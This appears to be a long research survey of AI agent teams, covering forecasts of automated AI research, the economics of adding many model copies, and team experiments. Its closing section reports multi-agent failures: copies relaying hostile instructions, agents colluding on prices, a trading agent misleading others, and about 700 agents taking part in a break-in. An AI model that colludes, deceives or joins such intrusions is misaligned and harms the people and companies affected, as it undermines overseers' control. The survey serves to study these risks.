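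Some recent results needed far less computation than Navier–Stokes. Anthropic reports that an unreleased Claude model found a new lower bound in research on the Riemann zeta function using two sessions and 31 million tokens, about 1/4,000 of the number the agents wrote for Navier–Stokes. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, describes ten problems that OpenAI's model solved for under $2,000 each, after at least a decade without progress on their main result. These were different problems, so they don't show that Navier–Stokes could have been solved with as little computation. Willison also points out that OpenAI did not reveal how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without success.

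## What do forecasters expect, and how have earlier forecasts done?

In 2025, forecasters expected AI companies to train their models for teamwork and, within about two years, to run hundreds of thousands of copies as automated researchers. At least one company has since trained a model to lead a team. AI also seems to be speeding up AI research about as much as the best-known scenario predicted for late 2026, although the estimates are rough. The largest AI workforces in that scenario don't appear until 2027, so nobody can check that prediction yet. Several of the most widely repeated ideas about AI organizations don't include a date or a way to test them.

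### Epoch AI's forecast

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI predicted that over the next one to two years, developers would stop defining the roles in agent teams by hand and instead rely on models that had learned to make such choices themselves. Their main example of a rigid setup was Anthropic's research system. Its engineers had defined a search agent and a citations agent, and had specified in the lead agent's instructions how many workers to start.

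Their argument starts with the time saved by splitting up tasks, which grows as tasks get longer. This matters to AI developers as well as their customers, because a developer that waits several days for each test of a new training method improves its models slowly. Agents that work in parallel on the same files have to coordinate, and a developer can't foresee every task they will face. The agents doing a task know more about it than the developer does, so they can better decide how many helpers it needs.

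Ho and Denain also cited the precedent of step-by-step prompting. People used to get better answers from models like GPT-4 by adding "let's think step by step" to a question, but developers later trained models that didn't need the instruction. Ho and Denain argued that a model could similarly learn not to start 50 agents on a simple task, given enough computing power for trial and error.

The forecasters expected cost to limit the use of agent teams in some products, since many consumers would accept a slightly worse answer to pay less. They also thought teams would help much only on tasks whose parts share little context. They were much less certain about what would happen beyond two years, when agents from different companies might have competing interests and a future type of model might do parallel work internally.

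The prediction about training came at least partly true within months, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot trained only the lead agent, whereas Ho and Denain had predicted agents that learn to coordinate with each other. They had also cited job advertisements for multi-agent specialists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed any such training by May 2026.

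Hand-written roles have not clearly faded. Anthropic's 1,000-agent Fermat team fits the forecast well, since the agents organized nearly all the work themselves, but in July 2026 Cursor gave its agents more specialized roles. Cursor mostly used other companies' models, which it couldn't retrain for teamwork, so written roles may have been its only option. The forecast runs until August 2027, and people may still disagree about the result then, because Ho and Denain didn't say how rare hand-written roles would have to become.

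### The workforce in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) gave much more specific numbers. The month-by-month scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its own models to speed up its research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a rougher scenario in August 2021. It correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but got many other things wrong.

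The main quantity in the scenario is the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers better training methods, which account for about half of AI progress, and excludes the growth in computing power, which accounts for the rest. If the multiplier is M and computing power grows at its normal rate, overall progress speeds up by roughly

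(M + 1) / 2

With M = 10, that is 5.5, and Kokotajlo and colleagues give a figure of about 5.

| Date in the scenario | Copies at work | Speed compared with a person | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Not given | Not given | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Not given | Not given | 3 |
| March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 times | 4 |
| June 2027 | 250,000 | Not given | 10 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 times | 50 |

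The 200,000 copies in March do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times. That equals 1.5 million top programmers working at normal speed, but research becomes only four times as fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, such as the chips needed for experiments, and to each extra programmer adding less than the one before.

By June, OpenBrain resembles a corporation of AIs with its own divisions and managers. The 250,000 copies use only 6% of the company's computing power, while experiments use 25%. Human researchers still give high-level feedback, and research would slow by half without them.

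In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, agents learn to code before they learn to work in large organizations. Organizations made of many copies of Agent-2, OpenBrain's model of January 2027, are not very effective. Once the next model has automated coding, OpenBrain uses it to build training exercises in large-scale coordination. In one exercise, the model must make research progress with "a thousand other copies," and more impressive results earn higher scores. This scoring would create an extreme form of the credit assignment problem, because one good idea could raise the reward of a thousand agents that ignored it.

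Actual teams reached this size early, in the Navier–Stokes project and the second Fermat run. A computer could check both results, so these teams are weaker evidence about open-ended research. OpenBrain's 200,000 copies are also the company's entire AI workforce rather than one team.

The scenario's dates reflect the year Kokotajlo and colleagues considered most likely, but their median estimates were later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, with about a one-in-five chance that events would move faster. The group also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold five times slower or faster. That year of the scenario could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years, which makes the 2027 dates quite hard to prove wrong.

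### Ahead of schedule or behind?

In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a new colleague graded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They concluded that reality was moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. They considered the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation," very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. In it, China's government starts to merge the country's AI companies into one national project, which had not happened. The scenario's biggest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The survey they had chosen showed no rise, though they suspected the survey was at fault.

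The score for research speed was low partly because the forecasters now think AI was helping researchers less in April 2025 than they had assumed. The actual starting point was therefore lower than the one in their forecast.

A few months later, a study with better access to a leading company's work suggested the opposite. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

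METR's doubling refers to all progress and the scenario's multiplier only to training methods, but the formula above allows a rough conversion. If AI caused the entire doubling, the multiplier would be 3, which OpenBrain reaches in January 2027. If AI caused 60% of the speedup, it would make overall progress 1.6 times as fast, and the multiplier would be 2.2. Either value would put Anthropic on schedule or slightly ahead. But at the low end of METR's interval, with AI causing 60% of the speedup, the multiplier would be less than 1.4, below the scenario's figure for early 2026.

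Outsiders can't narrow this range much. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's researchers also write that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even so, in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the findings as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner.

AI research had probably not been fully automated by the fall. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought the model probably could not do this, but was uncertain.

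### Dates that moved out and back

Forecasts of when AI will take over programming have moved by years in both directions since *AI 2027* came out. The forecasts in the table don't all use the same milestone. *AI 2027* uses a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does, but faster and more cheaply. Later forecasts mostly use a slightly weaker milestone, an automated coder, which is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

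| Forecast made | Expected date |
|---|---|
| April 2025, scenario | March 2027 |
| July 2025, the group's model | Median 1.5 years later than before |
| Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 |
| Spring 2026, Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026, if progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace | Mid-2027 |
| August 2026, if it continues at 60% | Early 2028 |

Around the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast, expecting autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034 (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). Within about three months, Kokotajlo had brought the median forecast for an automated coder forward by more than a year (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group had said in advance that its updates would go in both directions, but a forecast that shifts by a year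 in one quarter is not much use for planning.

The August update introduced a method that shows where the uncertainty comes from. Let U be coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The method assumes that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate, so the wait for an automated coder is

doubling time × log₂((U needed − 1) / (U now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These guesses give a date about 21 months later, in May 2028.

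The forecast depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees' estimates averaged 4, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. An experiment by METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. With the other two guesses unchanged, the forecast date for the automated coder is September 2027 if uplift is 4 and spring 2030 if it is 1.04.

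Kokotajlo drew some confidence from getting nearly the same date with two other methods, one based on time horizons and one on AI companies' revenue. But the same person chose the inputs for all three, which weakens the support this agreement provides. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the choices may have been subconsciously biased toward existing views. Its forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they would not have failed if a government slowed AI development and the date passed.

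### The trend in time horizons

METR updated its time-horizon measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the new figures show that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

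Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) also estimated this growth at tenfold a year, and attributed it to rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning. It said growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because spending could not keep rising so quickly once such training took up a sizable share of all computing power. Growth had not slowed by November 2026.

Another forecast, however, was too low. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called this forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

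Cotra's notes show what simple extrapolation would have predicted, starting from five hours in January:

| Period used to measure the trend | Doubling time | Predicted horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the more recent trends were much more accurate than the long one. Cotra's January forecast was too low mainly because it relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. The revised forecast of 100 hours now looks too high, but the comparison is loose because that forecast was for tasks like those METR used at the time, and the new set includes longer and more open-ended ones.

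The choice of tasks can change the trend as well as the level. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR revised its tasks in January 2026. Estimates for the longest tasks are also partly guesswork, because METR had timed people on only five of the 19 software tasks in the revised set that take a person more than eight hours.

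An agent with a horizon of one week may still fail at some jobs that take a week. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. METR staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work inside those companies than such forecasts imply.

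### Does any measure cover teams?

METR's time horizons compare one agent with one person. This makes little difference for short tasks, which a team could rarely split up, but it matters more for projects that would take one person a year, because people nearly always split those up.

Planned Obsolescence considers the possibility that most long projects are really collections of shorter tasks. If so, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work could contribute to a project of any size. Manager agents would divide the project, worker agents would do the parts, and good records would replace a single agent's memory of the whole. A time horizon based on one person's working time would shoot up, even though no individual agent had become much more capable.

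Cotra doubts that this will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. If METR's trend continued, the horizon would reach two months of work, about 350 hours, around October 2027. Even then, an agent would succeed at tasks of that length only half the time. If a project had 20 such parts and nobody checked or repeated any of them, the chance that all 20 succeeded would be about one in a million.

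Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Cotra's, suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, rather than one person. One person might take ten hours to count the mentions of horses in *Anna Karenina*, but 300 people could do it in a minute or two, so the task would count as very short. By this measure, the accounting program discussed earlier is a 16-hour task instead of a 30-hour one. At the time, few of METR's tasks were long enough for the two measures to differ much.

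Team time would measure a task's difficulty better, but researchers would still have to run teams of agents on the tasks to learn how well teams do. Coding uplift already includes teams indirectly, since a programmer who directs 100 agents gets credit for everything they finish, but it can't separate the benefit of teamwork from that of better models. None of these forecasts gives a date by which a team of a stated size will beat a single agent with the same budget.

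### The automated organization

Some of the most influential ideas about agent teams describe an end state but give no way to tell when it has been reached. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," in which millions of copies of a very capable model work separately or together. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain has one by June 2027. OpenAI has used a five-level scale of progress whose top level, "organizations," is AI that can do the work of an entire organization. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that fully automated firms would outcompete others largely because they could copy their best workers, along with their knowledge.

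These ideas help us think about what copying makes possible, but it is hard to judge whether they have come true. The Navier–Stokes team could reasonably be called a small country of geniuses, though a skeptic could object that it needed staff to choose its problem and pass ideas between groups.

A forecast with a date is still hard to check if the event is vague. In the discussion of *AI Superorganisms* (2025), one participant predicted that a shift to "AI superorganisms" would begin in August 2025, and that this phase would end in early 2026, when superorganisms run by different companies began to identify each other and interact. Another participant thought this was too fast and asked what a superorganism would look like in numbers. Cursor had run hundreds of agents on one project by January 2026, but there is no sign that these agents interacted with another company's. Whether the prediction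 was half right depends on whether a team of agents counts as a superorganism.

Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, argues that the frontier of AI is now what a colony of models can accomplish together. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, claim more narrowly that they expect deep breakthroughs to come from groups of agents that think differently from each other. They base this partly on research into human organizations and the philosophy of science. The Navier–Stokes proof only partly supports their claim, because the groups tried different approaches but all their agents were copies of one model.

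In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark makes a similar forecast with dates (Clark, 2026). He describes the company's staff as a layer of people who check the output of a growing "virtual organization" of agents. In one experiment, a single researcher set the initial directions for nine research agents, and Clark expects this arrangement to become normal. Anthropic would then have more teams, each with fewer people and more ambitious goals. Anthropic sells these agents, but Clark's predictions are specific enough to check. They appear below with the other main forecasts whose dates have not yet passed.

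| Prediction | Source | Date | Main difficulty in judging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superhuman coder | *AI 2027* | March 2027 | A company may keep it secret |
| A discovery by people and AI that later wins a Nobel Prize | Clark | April 2027 | The prize may come decades later |
| Hand-written team roles give way to trained coordination | Epoch AI | August 2027 | No threshold |
| Autonomous companies with tens of millions of dollars in revenue | Clark | November 2027 | How much a person may do |
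| An automated AI researcher | OpenAI's internal goal | March 2028 | OpenAI decides what counts |
| AI that designs its own successor without people | Clark | December 2028 | A company may keep it secret |

Cotra's forecast of full automation has a clearer test than most of these. Full automation would count as achieved if firing every researcher and engineer slowed a company's progress by only 25%. In early 2026, Cotra gave this a 10% chance by the end of the year. No company is likely to run the experiment, but people inside one could estimate the result.

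### What people and institutions slow down

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's abilities. On this view, a team of agents that can write a company's software in a week may change little for years if managers don't trust the result or customers can't adapt to it. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor also told MIT Technology Review that it was no surprise that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

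Anthropic's own experience gives this view some support. Clark writes that people often slow the agents down, and that one of the company's largest tasks is working out how to avoid this. Staff now spend more of their effort on testing code and on tools that let people see what the agents are doing. If people slow the agents down even at a company that builds them and wants to use them as much as possible, a bank or hospital will probably change more slowly.

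Yet METR's estimate suggests that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed while these human limits were still in place. Kapoor and colleagues could be right about most of the economy except the few companies whose product is AI. They can measure many of their results automatically and use a better training method without first persuading outside customers. *AI 2027* depends mainly on what happens inside such a company, while Clark's autonomous businesses also need customers, suppliers and banks willing to deal with them.

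## Would millions of copies speed up research in proportion?

Millions of copies would almost certainly not speed up research in proportion. Economists usually assume that 100 times as many researchers make discoveries well under 100 times as fast, and even the boldest AI forecasts allow for this. The dispute is about how much each extra copy adds. Nobody has measured this for large agent teams doing research, and much of the evidence on both sides is about other things, such as how many experiments a company runs.

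### The growth equation

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) starts from the standard equation, which goes back to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995. If L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of knowledge, then

rate of discovery = δ × L^a × A^b

where δ is a constant. The exponent b covers the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Existing knowledge provides better tools, but it also means that someone has already found the easier ideas. For example, AI researchers have already made the easy gain of removing duplicated text from their training data.

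The exponent a determines how much extra researchers add:

| Increase in researchers | Output if a = 1 | Output if a = 0.5 | Output if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 100 times | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| 10,000 times | 10,000 times | 100 times | 6.3 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 16 times |

Economists usually set a below 1, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random to test. Ten researchers test about 9.6 different ideas, 100 researchers test 63, and 1,000 researchers test practically all of them. Going from 10 researchers to 100 multiplies the number of ideas tested by 6.6, as if a were 0.82, but going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by only 1.6, as if a were 0.2. So an estimate of a based on a small team may be much too high for a million copies.

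Copies of one model may duplicate even more work than this, since they tend to have the same ideas. A shared list of claimed ideas would prevent most of the duplication, but 1,000 researchers would still have only 100 ideas to test.

Ideas also have to come in a certain order. Nobody can improve a training method before someone has invented it, however many researchers are free to help. The critical path limits a single project in the same way.

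### How forecasters use the discount

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the equation to technology as a whole, in a scenario where the effective number of researchers grows fivefold every year for a decade. Technology ends that decade at about 50 times its starting level, an increase that would normally take more than 300 years.

The calculation uses an estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, based on the economy between 1930 and 2015. That estimate assumes that a is 1. But the two exponents are hard to separate using historical data. Growth could have stayed slow despite many more researchers either because ideas got harder to find or because people duplicated work. If a is 0.5 and ideas get harder to find at half the estimated rate, the equation fits the long-run trend equally well. By a rough calculation, technology would then grow about 17-fold in the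 decade instead of 50-fold.

Forecasts about AI research concern a loop. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, and the extra copies improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on a ratio, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even without new chips, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli compares estimates of r from several fields:

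| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli's own estimate for AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All of these estimates come from a period when people did the research, so they already include whatever discount applies to people. If the same discount applies to copies, forecasters don't need to know a. But r is proportional to a, so a larger discount for copies would lower r. If a is 0.5 for people and 0.2 for copies, the estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.76, and the loop dies out.

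*AI 2027* also forecasts a speedup much smaller than the increase in labor, with AI labor equivalent to 1.5 million top programmers making research only four times as fast. If the fictional company had started with 1,000 programmers, a would be about 0.19. However, part of the gap is due to a shortage of chips.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

The standard equation treats many weak researchers as equivalent to fewer strong ones. Tadepalli points out that, by this equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This seems implausible, and the same claim about copies of a weak model would be equally implausible.

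Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks. AI can do a share α of them, people have to do the rest, and slow progress on one task holds back the others. With Tadepalli's main assumption about how well tasks can substitute for each other, even an unlimited number of copies can raise research capacity to at most

(1 / (1 − α))^2.56

times what people could manage alone. If AI can do half of the tasks, the limit is about 6 times, whether the company runs a million copies or a billion. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 360 times. The discount for parallel work applies on top of this, so with a = 0.5 the rate of discovery rises at most 2.4 times in the first case and 19 times in the second.

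Tadepalli ran this model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and 49% of the runs produced an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli says this does not mean the probability is 49%, because the inputs are too uncertain. In 80% of the runs, slow growth in software efficiency was a tighter limit than the range of tasks AI could do. The model leaves out the supply of chips for experiments, which may be the tightest limit.

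### Experiments as a bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, often by training a model, and a million copies can't run these tests any faster if they share the same chips. But they might need fewer tests if they choose them more carefully or learn more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well thinking can replace experiments. They calculated an elasticity of substitution from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as the price of each changed. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops them from adding much.

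The first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that adding more copies could keep speeding up research on the same chips. The second estimate took into account that tests on models of nearly the largest size become more expensive as those models grow. It was close to zero, which would mean that extra researchers add almost nothing without more experiments.

The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed over time.

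A formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt falls between these extremes. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives it as

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

With 100 times the labor and the same chips, progress is about 13 times as fast, compared with 100 times as fast if chips also increase 100-fold. The 0.55 therefore reduces the gain from adding researchers only when chips don't increase in proportion. More chips would not stop researchers from duplicating each other's work, so an estimate of a should separate the effect of duplication from the effect of limited chips.

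The same issue affects estimates of how much AI has already helped. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive, and those chips then cause part of the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't check this.

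### Naam's case against huge teams

In October 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) that parallel agents are much better at solving problems quickly than at solving harder ones. He wrote that the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as agents are added, and may stop altogether. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

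Naam compares curves from experiments with those that forecasters of an intelligence explosion assume. To put them on the same scale, he counts the gain from going from one agent to ten as one unit, then extends the curves to a billion agents. The total gain is about 14,600 units if output grows as the square root of the number of agents (a = 0.5), but only 9 if every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. No experiment has used close to a billion agents, so the size of the gap depends mostly on how one extends the curves.

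The ScaleMAS teams described earlier improved little on formal proofs beyond 16 agents, which is the kind of flattening that worries Naam. But a success rate can't go above 100%, so it has to flatten eventually, whatever happens to research. A team that improves from 90% to 99% raises its score by only a tenth, but it now solves nine out of ten of the problems it used to fail.

Naam's earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. This is good evidence that more AI activity doesn't automatically produce more experiments. It is much weaker evidence about *a*, because the extra tokens may have gone to longer reasoning rather than more parallel workers, and the experiments may have become larger or better. If the supply of chips limited the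 number of experiments, better teamwork could not have raised it much.

Naam also tentatively estimates that the software loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. If this refers to the same ratio as r, then r would be 0.1 to 0.2, far below all the central estimates in Tadepalli's table.

Naam regards these conclusions as provisional. In the October essay, Naam proposes ways to track whether agent teams are getting better at parallel work and makes predictions about newly released Anthropic data, treating the data as a natural experiment.

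### Can a team solve what one agent can't?

Better coordination could raise a, and even a small rise would matter for very large teams. A million times as many researchers would produce 16 times the output if a is 0.2, and 63 times if a is 0.3. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that past leaps in intelligence came from better social organization, such as language and writing, and that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. The essay does not measure how much this would help.

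In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small games that come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules by playing. In each team, identical agents worked in their own context windows and shared their findings in a common folder. They compared each team with the same number of agents working separately, counting the separate agents as successful if any one of them succeeded.

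| | 3 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Games solved by separate agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Games solved by a team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Separate agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

A single agent failed to solve one game, LP85, in all 64 attempts, but teams of five solved it 65% of the time. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves never solved it either. This is direct evidence that extra agents can do more than save time.

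Teams of five succeeded in only four of the 25 games, and Park and colleagues say the returns may diminish beyond five agents. The teams also wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the separate agents. When five agents had to share one agent's allowance of moves, they did worse than a single agent.

Two tasks closer to real research gave similar results. In one, agents wrote programs to pack irregular pieces into as small a rectangle as possible. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its program was too slow to benefit. A second agent got the idea working from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and a third improved the rule. The best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945, while the best of 60 single agents with the same time limit scored 0.883.

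In the other task, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent up to four days trying to write the smallest program that could recognize handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The team got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately. When one agent found a promising design, the other three adopted it within ten minutes. Human research groups can take much longer just to hear about a result, so copies probably have an advantage in sharing findings.

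The advantage depends on whether agents can tell which findings are worth adopting. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents had no reliable way to rank unfinished solutions, two agents that communicated did no better than two that worked separately. AI experiments often produce a clear score, but getting one for a large model can take many chips and several weeks. A team that can run only a few experiments could therefore find it harder to coordinate, and it can also test fewer ideas.

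### Speed, mathematics and better models

Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence weakens the forecasts less than it may seem to, because the growth equation predicts speed. If a large team solves the same research problems sooner, research goes faster, at least until the remaining problems are too hard for the team.

Speeding up the copies also helps more than adding more of them. If a is 0.5, 10,000 copies working at human speed do 100 times as much as one researcher. A thousand copies working ten times as fast do about 316 times as much, because each copy gets through the steps that must be done in order ten times as fast. This advantage disappears where the copies have to wait for experiments.

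Noam Brown, who works on agent teams at OpenAI, partly agrees with Naam. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Brown says that agents working in parallel are less efficient than a single agent that has all the context. Developers still use parallel agents because they don't want to wait three years for an answer.

The team that solved the Navier–Stokes problem seems to point the other way. Patel calculates that its tokens would take one person 4,000 years of full-time thinking, and was surprised that splitting the work among so many agents didn't cause a larger penalty. But there was no smaller team to compare it with, so the penalty could have been very large. Brown says that "we don't have very good science on multi-agent scaling" at this size. Mathematics also needs no training runs on scarce chips, so a high value of *a* in mathematics might not apply to AI research.

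Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on the blog Noahpinion, doubts that the limits of large teams matter much while models keep improving. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this. Five Sonnet 4.6 agents working together solved 8% of the games, but Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now easily does well on them. Smith's argument doesn't fully answer Naam, who was writing about copies of today's models. Better models also have to come from research, and the dispute is about how much copies can speed up that research.

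### Measuring the exponent

If only the number of agents changes, one can estimate a from two team sizes:

a = log(ratio of outputs) / log(ratio of team sizes)

The table applies this formula to some of the results above and to an earlier ScaleMAS test in which agents looked for contradictions in software documentation.

| Evidence | Increase in input | Increase in output | Apparent a |
|---|---|---|---|
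| OpenAI's research | 124 times the tokens | 1.6 times the experiments | 0.10 |
| ScaleMAS, contradictions | 16 to 128 agents | 1.7 times as many found | 0.26 |
| ARC-AGI-3, separate agents | 3 to 5 agents | 1.6 times the success rate | 0.9 |
| ARC-AGI-3, teams | 3 to 5 agents | 1.7 times the success rate | 1.1 |

The OpenAI figure measures neither researchers nor discoveries, so it shouldn't go into the growth equation. The other three figures come from varying the number of agents, but two cover only a tiny range of team sizes, and the ScaleMAS teams had a fixed number of contradictions to find. None of them justifies a confident estimate for a million copies.

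A better test would give teams of different sizes the same open-ended research problem, with a score that has no upper limit and enough chips for every agent's experiments. If ten agents took 40 days to reach a given score and 1,000 agents took ten days to reach the same score, the exponent a would be about 0.3. Repeating the test with a fixed supply of chips would show how much a shortage of experiments further reduces the speedup from adding agents.

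Testing Naam's distinction would require giving the smaller team more time. For example, 100 agents could work for one day and ten agents for ten days, using the same total computation. If the ten agents got as far, the extra agents would have added only speed. If the ten got stuck at a lower score, as the single agents did on LP85, the extra agents would have made a harder problem solvable.

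## What new risks arise when many instances interact?

A group of agents can do harm that tests of a single agent would not reveal. Copies of a model tend to overlook the same mistakes. They can pass errors and hostile instructions to each other, follow a majority that has no good reason for its choice, and leave a safety problem for another agent to fix. Researchers have mostly studied these effects one at a time, in small experiments. In July 2026, several appeared together when about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at another company.

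### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies group failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. It leaves out risks that would arise in much the same way with one system.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, where cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, where they pull left. When the two models shared a road, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each trained model followed its own rule, so testing it alone would probably not have revealed a problem.

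Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for others. In the GovSim benchmark, agents share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced of 15 models, the shared resource survived only 54% of the time.

Collusion happens when agents cooperate although people want them to compete. In 2017, German gas stations began to adopt software that adjusts prices automatically. Where two stations competed, adoption raised profit margins by 28%. The programs had apparently learned not to undercut each other.

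Instances that work for one developer usually share a goal, so miscoordination is the failure most teams run into, as the pairs in CooperBench did. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating. But better models could make conflict and collusion worse, because those problems come from the agents' aims.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely:

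| Factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A trading agent learned to mislead others about market conditions |
| Network effects | Small faults spread or add up across connections | News articles lost facts as a model rewrote them again and again |
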